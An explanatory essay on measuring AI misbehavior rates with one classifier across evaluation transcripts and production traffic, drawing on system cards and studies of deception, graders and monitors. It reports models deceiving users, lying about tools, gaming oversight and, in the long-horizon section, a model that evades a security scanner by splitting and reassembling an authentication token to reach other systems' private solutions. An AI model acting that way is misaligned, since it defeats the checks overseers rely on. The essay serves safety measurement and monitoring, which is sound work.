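# Using the same classifier on AI evaluation transcripts and production traffic

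## Laboratory rates, production rates and the case for one classifier

Before releasing a large language model, developers test it and count how often it lies, cheats or helps with something it should refuse. Each test produces an evaluation transcript, such as the log of a coding agent given a task it could not finish. Developers also count misbehavior in samples of production traffic, meaning the conversations and agent sessions of actual users, or in close imitations of it. The two counts often use different definitions of misbehavior. One way to make them comparable is to have a single classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, label both sets of transcripts.

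OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document it published for its GPT-5 models on August 7, 2025, includes both kinds of count. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking, the family's reasoning model, and its predecessor o3 for deception, by which it means that the answer shown to the user misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. One test gave the models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as missing network access. Another had them answer questions with broken browsing tools. A third used CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the images removed.

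| Where the deception rate comes from | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Missing images | 9% | 87% |
| Apollo Research's test scenarios | about 4% | about 8% |
| Conversations representative of production | about 2.1% | about 4.8% |

The bottom row comes from a separate instrument, a monitor that OpenAI ran over the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) in a large set of conversations representative of production data. The percentages in that row are the shares of responses that the monitor flagged. The row above it comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for covert and deceptive behavior.

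The production figures soon circulated as plain facts about the models. *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that o3 "had deceptive reasoning" in about 4.8 percent of responses and that GPT-5 cut that to 2.1 percent. The article includes OpenAI's estimates of the monitor's accuracy, but OpenAI had counted responses the monitor flagged, and the GPT-5 figure came from a near-final version of the model. Comparing 17 percent with 2.1 percent also does not show that GPT-5 deceives eight times as often in a test as in real use.

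### How a transcript becomes a rate

The first step is to write a rubric, which defines what counts and gives instructions for applying that definition. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for instance, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI track a category that covers a model telling the user it is working in the background when it is not. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so a language model, called a model-based grader, reads each transcript and labels it according to the rubric. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking label the last assistant turn of each conversation.

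Graders miss some bad responses and flag some acceptable ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, so the prevalence, or base rate, is 5%. If the grader flags 40 of those 50, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 honest responses, its false-positive rate is 2%. Of the 59 responses it flagged, 40 are deceptive, so its precision is 68%. The published rate would be 5.9%, although the true rate is 5%. OpenAI found false positives in its tests of GPT-5.5, where it traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translation.

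A developer can also accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. For the monitor that screens GPT-5's answers about biology, OpenAI accepted a precision of 0.647 on hard cases to get a recall of 0.838, because it would rather block some harmless answers than miss dangerous ones. That choice suits a filter, but using the filter's flags on those cases to count dangerous answers would overstate their number by about 30%.

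Production traffic can't directly show how an unreleased model behaves, because an older model wrote the answers. With resampling, the evaluator keeps a stored conversation up to a user message, drops whatever followed and has the new model write the next answer. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took de-identified conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last answer in each. OpenAI calls the systematic version of this "deployment simulation".

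### What the GPT-5 figures count

"Deception" means different things in different rows of the table. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December card for GPT-5.2, describes the missing-image test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, so a guess counts as deception. The production monitor looked for a mismatch between the model's reasoning and what it told the user. The December card's categories include lying about what a tool returned, fabricating citations, sounding surer in the answer than in the reasoning, and claiming to do background work. One category in the August figures was answers that left out sources when the system prompt required them, and OpenAI noted that in many of these cases no relevant source existed.

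Detection also differs. Whoever builds an impossible task knows in advance that any claim to have finished it is false. No one has that knowledge about a production conversation, so the monitor must infer dishonesty from the reasoning text and will miss any false claim that the reasoning does not reveal. The prompts also differ by design, since every task in the coding test is impossible for the model, while most people ask ChatGPT for things it can do.

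Ratios between models are as hard to interpret as the rates themselves. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the rate fell by a factor of 2.8 on impossible coding tasks, 5.5 on broken tools and nearly 10 on missing images, but only 2.3 in the representative conversations. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking in environments like the first three and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. Perhaps the training worked best in situations that resembled it, or perhaps the monitor's broader definition covered behaviors that the training did not affect. The published numbers fit both explanations, and running one grader over both sets of transcripts would be one way to start distinguishing them.

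Four months later, the production and laboratory rates moved in opposite directions. OpenAI reported that the production deception rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6% to 25.6%, and the rate on missing images, where the prompt set strict output requirements, rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. The rate on broken tools hardly changed, from 9.4% to 9.1%. OpenAI attributes the increases largely to what the tests counted as deception. Some image prompts demanded only an integer, and the model followed that format instead of admitting that it saw no image. In some coding tasks, the assignment did not match the codebase, and the model tried to write the whole codebase from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign.

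The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The missing-image rate still rose from 34.1% to 54% with lenient output requirements, so the format accounts for only part of the increase. The explanation is also the developer's interpretation of its own model's failures. Someone who saw only those two tests would have thought GPT-5.2 the more deceptive model, whereas the production figure alone would have suggested it was much less deceptive.

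Two graders can give different results on identical transcripts. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared a general monitor, which looks for anything suspicious, with graders written for particular tests. On one set of tests for scheming, the monitor often flagged conduct as broadly suspicious when the test's own grader did not count it as the relevant failure. In other cases, the model attempted misconduct and then confessed, and the grader counted the attempt but the monitor did not flag it. Monitors had appeared to get worse at detecting misbehavior on these tests, and after a manual review, OpenAI thought this mismatch might explain much of the drop. It decided to leave the tests out of future system cards until it had a version without the problem.

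Agreement between two such figures would prove as little as disagreement. Apollo's 4% and 8% are fairly close to the production monitor's 2.1% and 4.8%. But Apollo designed its scenarios to elicit deception, and it counted trajectories (an agent's whole run through a task), while the monitor counted single responses. OpenAI cautioned that it did not expect Apollo's rates to reflect normal production traffic.

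### The argument for a shared classifier

The natural remedy is to use the same classifier in evaluations and in production. OpenAI has moved some way toward this. For GPT-5.4, it automatically labeled resampled production conversations for disallowed content and several kinds of deception. For GPT-5.5, it again estimated disallowed content on production-like traffic, and it also evaluated coding agents by resampling its internal traffic. With GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in the external deployment, using a system that parallels its internal one.

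Some prominent numbers still come from purpose-built tests. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model went beyond the authorized target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. This result does not establish whether a classifier using the same definition would find a similar drop in real sessions.

A shared classifier would help to answer it on certain conditions. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

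1. The measurement procedure is the same in both settings. This covers everything that turns transcripts into a rate, including the rubric, the judge model, the threshold and the unit of counting.
2. The label picks out the same behavior in both settings.
3. The classifier makes errors at equal rates in both settings, or the evaluator corrects for the difference.
4. Nothing drifts between the two measurements, whether in the classifier, the policy it applies or the traffic it reads.
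5. The production sample represents real use.
6. The test situations are like the real ones, or the evaluator accounts for how they differ.

If all six premises hold, the laboratory and production rates are comparable. Each premise rules out one explanation for a gap between them, leaving only the model's behavior and chance variation in sampling.

A developer can largely ensure that tests and production use the same procedure by choosing to do so. The other premises depend on facts, and the published figures give reasons to doubt them in particular cases. OpenAI estimated the precision (81%) and recall (84%) of its GPT-5 monitor, but where it reported test rates, it gave no matching estimates for the graders. It conceded that its estimates for GPT-5.4 were imperfect because both the traffic and its own evaluation pipelines change over time. The 1.6% figure for GPT-5.2 came from pre-release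 A/B tests, in which a share of users receives the new model, so applying it to all later users assumes that the test users were representative.

Similarity between test and production situations may be the hardest condition to meet. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the deception rate on one test, which pressures the model to falsify a log, rose from 3.4% to 21% when the system prompt stated the model's goal more forcefully. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research found GPT-5 reasoning about how the environment would grade it in 48% of samples, and few users give it a reason to do that in production.

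Rates from two different classifiers can in principle be compared if both classifiers target the same definition and the evaluator knows each one's errors well enough to correct for them. Measuring those errors takes a lot of work and requires human labels or transcripts with a known answer, so sharing a classifier is mostly a way to have fewer unknowns. The drawback is that a shared classifier must also work on production conversations, so it can't use details specific to one test. A classifier written for an impossible coding task, for example, can use the fact that the task is impossible. A developer might reasonably keep the specialized classifier for finding faults and run the shared one beside it for comparison.

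### Three strengths of comparability

Laboratory and production rates are comparable in the weakest useful sense if they rank models measured at about the same time in the same order. The figures for GPT-5 and o3 meet this standard, since gpt-5-thinking has the lower rate in every row of the table. With only two models, there are only two possible orders, so this is weak evidence.

A stronger claim is that when the laboratory rate rises from one release to the next, the production rate rises too. For two models measured side by side, this is the same as ranking them in the same order. Over months it is harder to satisfy, because a change in the grader or in what people ask can turn a fall into a rise even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's laboratory and production figures on sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, do agree in direction. On a fixed set of messages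 that resemble production traffic, OpenAI scored GPT-4o at 0.145 and its successor gpt-5-main at 0.052, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The deception figures for GPT-5.2 do not agree in direction on the coding tasks or the missing images.

The strongest claim is agreement in level, where a laboratory rate of 2% means that about 2% of real responses show the behavior. A grader that doubled every rate would preserve the order of the models and the direction of every change, but the rates would be wrong even if the laboratory and production rates matched. Estimating the true level therefore requires correcting for the grader's errors, even when they are equal in both settings. Williams and colleagues call agreement in direction "directional accuracy" and agreement in level "rate calibration".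 They consider calibration the most ambitious measure of success, since a forecast that gets the levels right will also get the directions right. A developer can often decide whether a new model is worse than the old one from the direction alone, but needs the level to estimate how many users a model will mislead in a week.

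## What has to match for two measurements to use the same classifier

Two rates can share a classifier in four senses, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. Same label name. Both rates go by the name "deception", for instance, but each has its own definition.
2. Same rubric text. Both graders apply the same written definition and instructions, though the graders may be different models.
3. Same rubric and judge model. The same version of one model applies the same text in both settings.
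4. Same measurement procedure. The rules for sampling, the preparation of the transcripts, the threshold and the unit of counting match too.

Only a shared measurement procedure satisfies the first premise of the argument for a shared classifier. The looser matches leave room for large differences.

Two measurements with the same name may not measure the same thing, as OpenAI's various counts of deception show. Even a shared definition can give different results when its wording changes. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, a language model judged 398 pairs of self-descriptions for redundancy. It marked 5.8% of them (about 23 pairs) as redundant when the prompt was in Japanese and 0.3% (about one pair) when the prompt was in English.

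Changing the judge while keeping the rubric can matter as much. In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft paper, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user in 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, then gave three judges the same transcripts and the same ten-criterion rubric for deception. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found deception in 20% of the conversations, GPT-5.5 in 18% and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 5%. When the researchers ran the GPT-5.5 judge five more times, its result stayed between 17% and 19%, so random variation in a judge's answers doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

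The near-agreement between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 was also misleading. Of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, only 10 were flagged by both. Opus 4.7 more often objected to mild concessions the model made under user pressure, and GPT-5.5 more often objected to literal factual errors. The choice of judge also changed which model scored best. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 82% and Opus 4.7 scored 64%. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 80% and Opus 4.7 scored 97%. A developer who used one judge for tests and the other for production could see the ranking reverse even though neither model had changed.

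Some judges are closer substitutes than others. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judge models scored the same transcripts for harmful compliance, reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) and sycophancy. The rank correlation between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 was between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. For pairs that included MiniMax M2.5, it was between 0.60 and 0.73. A developer who has to replace a judge can run the old and new ones on the same transcripts to see how much the scores change.

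### OpenAI's 20 categories

The deployment-simulation study by Williams and colleagues used nearly the same grading procedure on simulated and real conversations. They fixed a grader prompt for each of 20 categories of misbehavior and used those prompts on both sets. GPT-5 Thinking, set to high reasoning effort, did all the grading. The effort setting is part of the classifier because it controls how much the model reasons before it chooses a label.

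Eleven of the categories cover disallowed or sensitive content: harassment, hate, extremism, violence, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing, mental health, and emotional reliance. The other nine cover misaligned behavior and awareness of being tested. The table shows some categories from each group.

| Category | What counts | Grader reads the chain of thought |
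|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misreporting what a tool returned, or inventing a result and crediting it to a tool | Yes |
| Fabricated facts | Stating something as true when the chain of thought indicates that it is not | Yes |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have finished the task or answered the question without having done so | Yes |
| Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation or clarification and leaving the task undone | Yes |
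| Has evaluation awareness | Writing in the chain of thought that this is an evaluation | Yes |
| Mental health | Reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | No |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependence, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship with the user | No |

These definitions are narrower than the names suggest. A wrong date doesn't count as a fabricated fact if the model's reasoning shows no doubt about it, though a factuality test would count it as an error. One response can also belong to several categories, for example when the model invents a search result and presents it as finished work, so adding up the 20 rates would overstate the share of responses with a problem.

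Rates of emotional reliance from two tests can measure different things even if the tests share a rubric and a judge. Williams and colleagues' grader labels only the final assistant turn of a real or resampled conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a separate test in which a simulated user tries to provoke bad answers over a long exchange, and OpenAI checks every assistant message. Dependence tends to develop gradually, so a label on the last turn could miss an earlier message that encouraged it.

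### What the judge reads

A grader that labels a single turn may also see the rest of the conversation, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tool calls and their results, and the chain of thought. Each of these can change the label. For instance, a grader that can't see the system prompt can't detect whether an answer left out sources that the prompt required.

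Williams and colleagues gave the chain of thought to the graders for misaligned behavior but not to those for disallowed content. Two of the definitions, fabricated facts and evaluation awareness, require it. Graders can often apply others without it, since comparing a tool's output with the model's account of that output may be enough to reveal a lie. Removing the chain of thought increased the average forecasting error somewhat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

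A classifier can also flag more transcripts when it reads the chain of thought. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4, a monitor looked for signs that the model had used a hint stored in its memory. The model's reasoning often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, so the monitor flagged that reasoning. A separate grader of the final answers found no effect from the hint, and OpenAI counted those flags as false positives. Whether they were errors depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect the model using the hint in its reasoning or changing its answer because of it.

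OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes monitors that read only the chain of thought, monitors that read only actions and outputs, and monitors that read everything. OpenAI uses the third kind in production. Its flags and those of an action-only monitor in a test are based on different evidence, even if the rubric and judge model are the same.

Some tests give the judge information that no production transcript contains. For Astra, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for oversight gaming, in which a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored in a way that undermines the test. In one cyber test, the judge was given a description of the setup, including that OpenAI had planted a vulnerable server as bait. A classifier shared with production would have to work without that description.

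Preparing the transcripts can change the labels too. OpenAI removes identifying details from production conversations before grading them, and it suspects that this causes false positives for fabricated facts, perhaps at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It said it would investigate. If the suspicion is right, running synthetic test transcripts through the same de-identification step would make the two settings more alike, though the altered text might still cause different errors in each setting.

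### Thresholds and human review

A rubric needs a rule for doubtful cases. Fogliato and colleagues kept the transcripts, criteria and GPT-5.5 judge fixed and changed only how much evidence the judge needed to flag a violation. About 80% of conversations passed when any plausible evidence was enough, and more than 90% passed when the evidence had to be unambiguous.

The choice of severity level also affects the reported rate. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment as a coding agent on 54,218 internal tasks and had a monitor grade each final turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor graded 34 turns (0.063%) at severity 3 and none at severity 4. It graded 13.62% at severity 1 or 2, which includes overstating confidence or success. Either percentage could be reported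 as Astra's rate of misaligned behavior, although the second is more than 200 times the first.

The threshold also affects comparisons between models. Astra had 53% fewer flags at severity 3 than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 73 on the same tasks. At severities 1 and 2, Astra's rate was only 30% lower than Sol's rate of 19.46%.

People may then review the transcripts that the monitor flagged. If they discard false alarms in production but not in tests, the production rate will look lower for that reason alone. OpenAI estimated 81% precision for its GPT-5 monitor, so perfect review would cut the published rate from 2.1% to about 1.7%. Reviewers also see only the transcripts that the monitor passes to them. For GPT-5.5, people mainly reviewed internal coding transcripts at severity 3 or 4. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI had labeled as borderline severity 3, the monitor assigned severity 3 or higher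 only 69% of the time, but severity 2 or higher 98.2% of the time.

That threshold was also sensitive to the rubric's wording. OpenAI removed all or nearly all of a category's description from the monitor's prompt, then reran the monitor on production examples from that category. OpenAI estimated that 95% of the severity 3 traffic would still receive at least severity 2, but less than half would still receive severity 3. A shorter prompt could therefore halve a published rate of severe misbehavior even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

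Reviewers can apply an unwritten threshold of their own. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared three judges with a human annotator on 30 transcripts, ten for each judge. Two judges matched the annotator in every case the annotator could decide. The third disagreed three times, each time over an agent that had edited comments or documentation, without changing the program's behavior, when the user had only asked a question. The researchers kept the strict rule, under which any edit counts. If they had let such edits pass without saying so, they would have been measuring a different behavior. The sample was small, but reviewers of production flags could easily disagree in the same way.

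### Turns, conversations and claims

Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000 assistant turns, which differ from the share of conversations that contain a problem. If each turn has a problem with probability *p*, and turns are independent, the chance that a conversation of *n* turns contains at least one problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1% per turn, that chance is about 1% for ten turns and about 9.5% for a hundred.

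Real turns are unlikely to be independent, since a user who gets one bad answer may keep pursuing the same subject. If every affected conversation were bad from start to finish, the rate for ten-turn conversations would stay at 0.1%. The true rate must be between 0.1% and 1%, and finding it requires labels for whole conversations.

The sampling method can also favor long conversations. Williams and colleagues drew user turns at random, so a conversation with 50 eligible turns was 50 times as likely to supply a given draw as a conversation with one. Drawing conversations at random and grading the last turn of each would give both conversations equal weight. If misbehavior is more common late in long conversations, the two methods will produce different rates even with the same traffic and grader.

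The two measurements also need the same rule for what counts in the denominator. Fogliato and colleagues first have the judge decide whether each criterion applies, and they leave a transcript out of the rate if none does. For example, a criterion about false claims of running a tool doesn't apply if the system never called one. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 turns involve a tool, and the model misreports the tool's output in 20 of them. The rate is 0.2% of all turns but 1% of the turns that involve a tool. A test made up entirely of tool tasks would naturally measure the second rate, while a sample of all production traffic would measure the first.

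The result also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response. For example, suppose a model makes ten independent claims per response and gets 5% of them wrong. About 40% of its responses will contain an error. If its successor makes twelve claims and gets 4% wrong, about 39% will. The error rate per claim has fallen by a fifth, but a user who needs an error-free answer is hardly better off.

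### Long agent sessions

A turn in a coding session can be much larger than a turn in a chat. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls, and a single user request may trigger many of them. Astra's 0.063% therefore isn't in the same unit as a rate per ChatGPT turn, even though OpenAI labeled the final assistant turn in both cases.

Splitting sessions into single actions has a different drawback, because each step in a sequence can look acceptable although nobody would approve the outcome. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) draws this conclusion from an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. On one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's backend. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split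 the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

Counting single actions could miss such a case. If five out of 1,000 sessions reach a forbidden outcome through individually allowed actions, a perfect action-level grader would report no violations, while a perfect session-level grader would report a rate of 0.5%. OpenAI's example is less clear-cut because the model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. An action-level grader with access to that text might have caught it.

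OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can stop a session. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It gave no percentages, and the replayed model did not always misbehave again, so the result can't be used to estimate the monitor's recall.

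By September, OpenAI was monitoring full trajectories, including the chain of thought, in its internal use of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But its simulation of Astra's deployment labeled final turns. To check the simulation against the deployed monitor's alerts, OpenAI would have to relabel one set of transcripts so that both used the same unit.

### What the model writes and what users receive

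A production rate can describe the model's own answers or the answers that reach users after filters and other safeguards. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would be marked as potentially violating its harassment policy. This figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected the rate in the product to be lower. An evaluator who compared a test of the model alone with a sample of delivered answers would attribute the filters' effect to the model. To avoid this, the evaluator needs logs of the model's answers from before any filter blocked or replaced them.

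Instructions to the model can have a similar effect. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces, with and without the policy that tells the model when to ask the user for confirmation. Without the policy, OpenAI found misaligned outcomes in 18.8% of cases for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Users get the policy by default, so the setup that includes it matches production better, while the setup without it shows more about what training achieved.

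A monitor that can stop a session also changes how many suspicious steps there are to count. If it pauses an agent after the first suspicious step, the later steps never happen, whereas in a test without the monitor the agent carries on. Counting sessions with at least one attempt would reduce this problem, if the evaluator includes the sessions the monitor stopped.

### What a report has to state

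Fogliato and colleagues attach to every rate a written specification of the behavior, the setting and the instruments. Comparing a test rate with a production rate requires such a specification for both, along with evidence about the judge's errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends checking the judge against trusted labels and reporting how often it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a response, both overall and for each line of the rubric. A high consistency score can't replace this check, because errors that cluster together can raise the score.

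To say that two rates share a classifier in the strict sense, a developer must report the following for each rate. If the entries differ, the developer can still claim the same rubric or the same judge, as long as it names the differences.

- The full text of the rubric, including its language and any information about a particular test that the judge received.
- The judge model, its version and its reasoning effort, and how the evaluator combined repeated judgments.
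- What the judge read (the last turn or the whole session, the system prompt, the tool calls, the chain of thought) and which part of it the judge labeled.
- What the evaluator removed or altered beforehand, including identifying details and attachments.
- The evidence or severity needed for a flag.
- Whether people reviewed the flags, which ones they saw and what rule they applied.
- What counts as one case, which cases belong in the denominator and how the evaluator drew the sample.
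- Whether the outputs came from the model alone or from the full product, and under which system prompt.
- The dates of the measurement and any change to the grader between them.
- The judge's recall and false-positive rate, measured separately on test transcripts and on production traffic.

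## Whether one label picks out the same behavior in tests and in real use

Rates from tests and real use may not be comparable even when a developer uses the same rubric, judge model, threshold and unit of counting for both. The classifier may detect a larger share of lies in test transcripts than in real conversations, or it may flag honest answers as lies more often in one setting than in the other. To rule this out, the developer needs evidence about the classifier's errors in each setting. For some behaviors, the developer also needs to decide what the label should cover.

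### What measurement equivalence requires

A classifier has measurement equivalence if the chance of a flag, given what the model did, is the same in tests and in production. For a yes-or-no label such as deception, the classifier must flag the same share of deceptive responses in both settings (equal recall) and the same share of honest ones (equal false-positive rate). The rate of deception itself may differ, since that is what the evaluator wants to find out.

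The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, where researchers usually call it measurement invariance. They might ask, for instance, whether a personality questionnaire works the same way in two languages. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an argument against judging AI systems by tests designed for humans, use a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993. An answer *X* is invariant with respect to a group *g* if

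*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

for every value *y* of the trait *ξ*, where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. If you already know how extraverted someone is, learning which group they belong to doesn't help you predict their answer. For a classifier, *X* is the flag, *ξ* is what the model did, and *g* is the setting. When invariance fails, Sühr and colleagues conclude, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups. Both can happen to a classifier. The judge may read production transcripts badly, or "deception" may cover different acts there.

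Psychometricians also recognize weaker degrees of invariance. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023), which checks whether a school test treats boys and girls alike, goes through them in order. Under metric invariance, scores rise by the same amount with the trait in both groups. Scalar invariance adds that they start from the same point. A classifier has a slope and a starting point too:

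flagged rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × prevalence

If only the slope matches, the same fall in real misbehavior produces the same fall in both measured rates, but the levels don't compare.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a system misbehave that a judge counts as successful. In one example, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time and the judge judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other. Recall minus the false-positive rate is 60 points on both, so a ten-point fall in the true rate would lower either measured rate by six points. A developer could therefore trust the direction of every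 change within each system and still see a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems. The same arithmetic applies when comparing a test with production traffic.

A classifier with a good overall score can still have very different error rates under different conditions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using six kinds of prompt. An automatic pipeline labeled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

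Those extremes rest on one answer out of 38 and seven out of 21, and a statistical test couldn't confirm that the rates differed. The reference labels also came from a language model, so an "error" here means that two automated labels disagreed. Crayton's comparison on 300 matched cases provides stronger evidence. By the pipeline's labels, a prompt that expressed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The pipeline had overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

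Crayton's prompts differed by little more than a sentence or two, but a constructed coding task and a real session can differ in length, subject, language and formatting. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that the measured success of attacks falls as answers get longer, and they think it plausible that the judge's errors vary with length. If so, a classifier tested on short transcripts would make different errors on long ones.

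### Whether the rubric is simply the definition

A developer could object that "deceptive" just means "flagged by this judge under this rubric". There would then be no separate fact about deception for the classifier to get right or wrong, and the flagged rate would be the deception rate wherever anyone measured it. This is a form of operationalism, the position that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it.

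One advantage of this position is that nobody has to settle what deception is before counting it. A developer who only wants to know whether a new release triggers the same flag as the last one needs only a stable procedure. OpenAI's wording sometimes comes close to this position. Its harassment figure for GPT-5.5 is the share of turns that OpenAI estimates "would be marked as potentially violating" its policy. Read only as a claim about what would be marked, the figure needs no further defense.

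Problems arise when someone uses the rate for another purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A classifier could apply that definition perfectly in every setting, but the rate would not measure safety. The researchers therefore separate the judge from the criterion it stands in for. People who read the rate care about the criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates a policy.

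Confusing a measure with the thing it measures has done harm in medicine. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes programs that give extra care to patients with complex health problems. Many of these programs used models that treated the patients with the highest expected costs as those with the greatest needs. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. The relation between cost and need differed between the groups, which is a failure of measurement equivalence. Anyone who defined need as cost could not have noticed this difference.

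The same mistake would distort a risk estimate. Suppose a developer multiplies a flagged rate of 1% by 100 million responses a week and concludes that the model misleads users a million times a week. If half the flags are for fiction that users requested, and the classifier misses nothing, the true number is 500,000, even if the developer defines "misleading" as whatever fits the rubric.

Operationalism also makes it impossible to replace a judge with a better one, since each judge would define its own concept. On this view, the three judges that disagreed about deception in Fogliato and colleagues' study measured three different things. OpenAI evidently doesn't view its own graders this way, because it describes some of their flags as false positives.

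The objection has some force, because "what the model really did" also needs a definition. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from political science with four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. In this framework, people who disagree about whether fiction counts as deception are disagreeing about the definition, while whether the judge recognizes fiction is a question about the instrument.

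A workable standard for "really did" is the verdict that informed reviewers would reach if they applied the explicit definition knowing all the facts of the case. Reviewers will still disagree about some cases, but the standard makes the classifier's errors measurable. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so evaluators must examine it again whenever they move it. This applies to moving a classifier from a test suite to production traffic.

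### Cases that look alike in a transcript

In OpenAI's test of broken browsing tools, the tester disables the browser, while in production a search service may go down on its own. A model that reports results it never received has done the same thing in both cases, so the label should be the same. The evidence may differ, though, because a tester can make the tool return a clear error every time, while a real outage might return an empty page or an old copy of the right one. A model can honestly mistake an old copy for a current page, and a judge can miss a lie because the log looks like that of a successful search. Recall measured in the test may therefore not hold in production, even though the label means the same thing.

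Telling the judge that the tool was disabled would widen the difference. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) suggests how much such knowledge can matter. It kept the judge models the same across prompting conditions, and error rates were high in one that imitates applications where no reference answer exists.

Role-play complicates the definition of deception. If a user asks for a scene with a swindler, the model will write false promises without deceiving anyone. The judge can only recognize this if it has the message that set up the fiction, which may be far back in the conversation. Crayton's study contains a similar difficulty. One of the prompts allowed models to answer hypothetically, so a model that described an invented film might have been following instructions. In a small comparison of that prompt with one that appealed to authority,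 the rates of unsupported claims differed by 22.9 points according to the pipeline and 25.0 according to the reference labels. Crayton still declined to treat the difference as an effect of pressure, because the two prompts permitted different things. Even an accurate classifier can't make a comparison valid if the same words count as a violation under one prompt but follow the instructions under the other. A rubric for deception should therefore exclude fiction that the user requested, or count it separately.

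A transcript may not show whether an action was authorized. Suppose an agent deletes a project's cloud data and nothing in the log shows that the user allowed it. In a test, the tester wrote the whole situation, so if the log contains no permission, there was none. In production, the user may have given permission in an earlier session or through a company policy. The judge will flag both deletions, and some of the production flags will be wrong. The judge can also miss a forbidden act when the prohibition exists only outside the transcript. A stronger judge model wouldn't fix either error, because it would read the same incomplete transcript.

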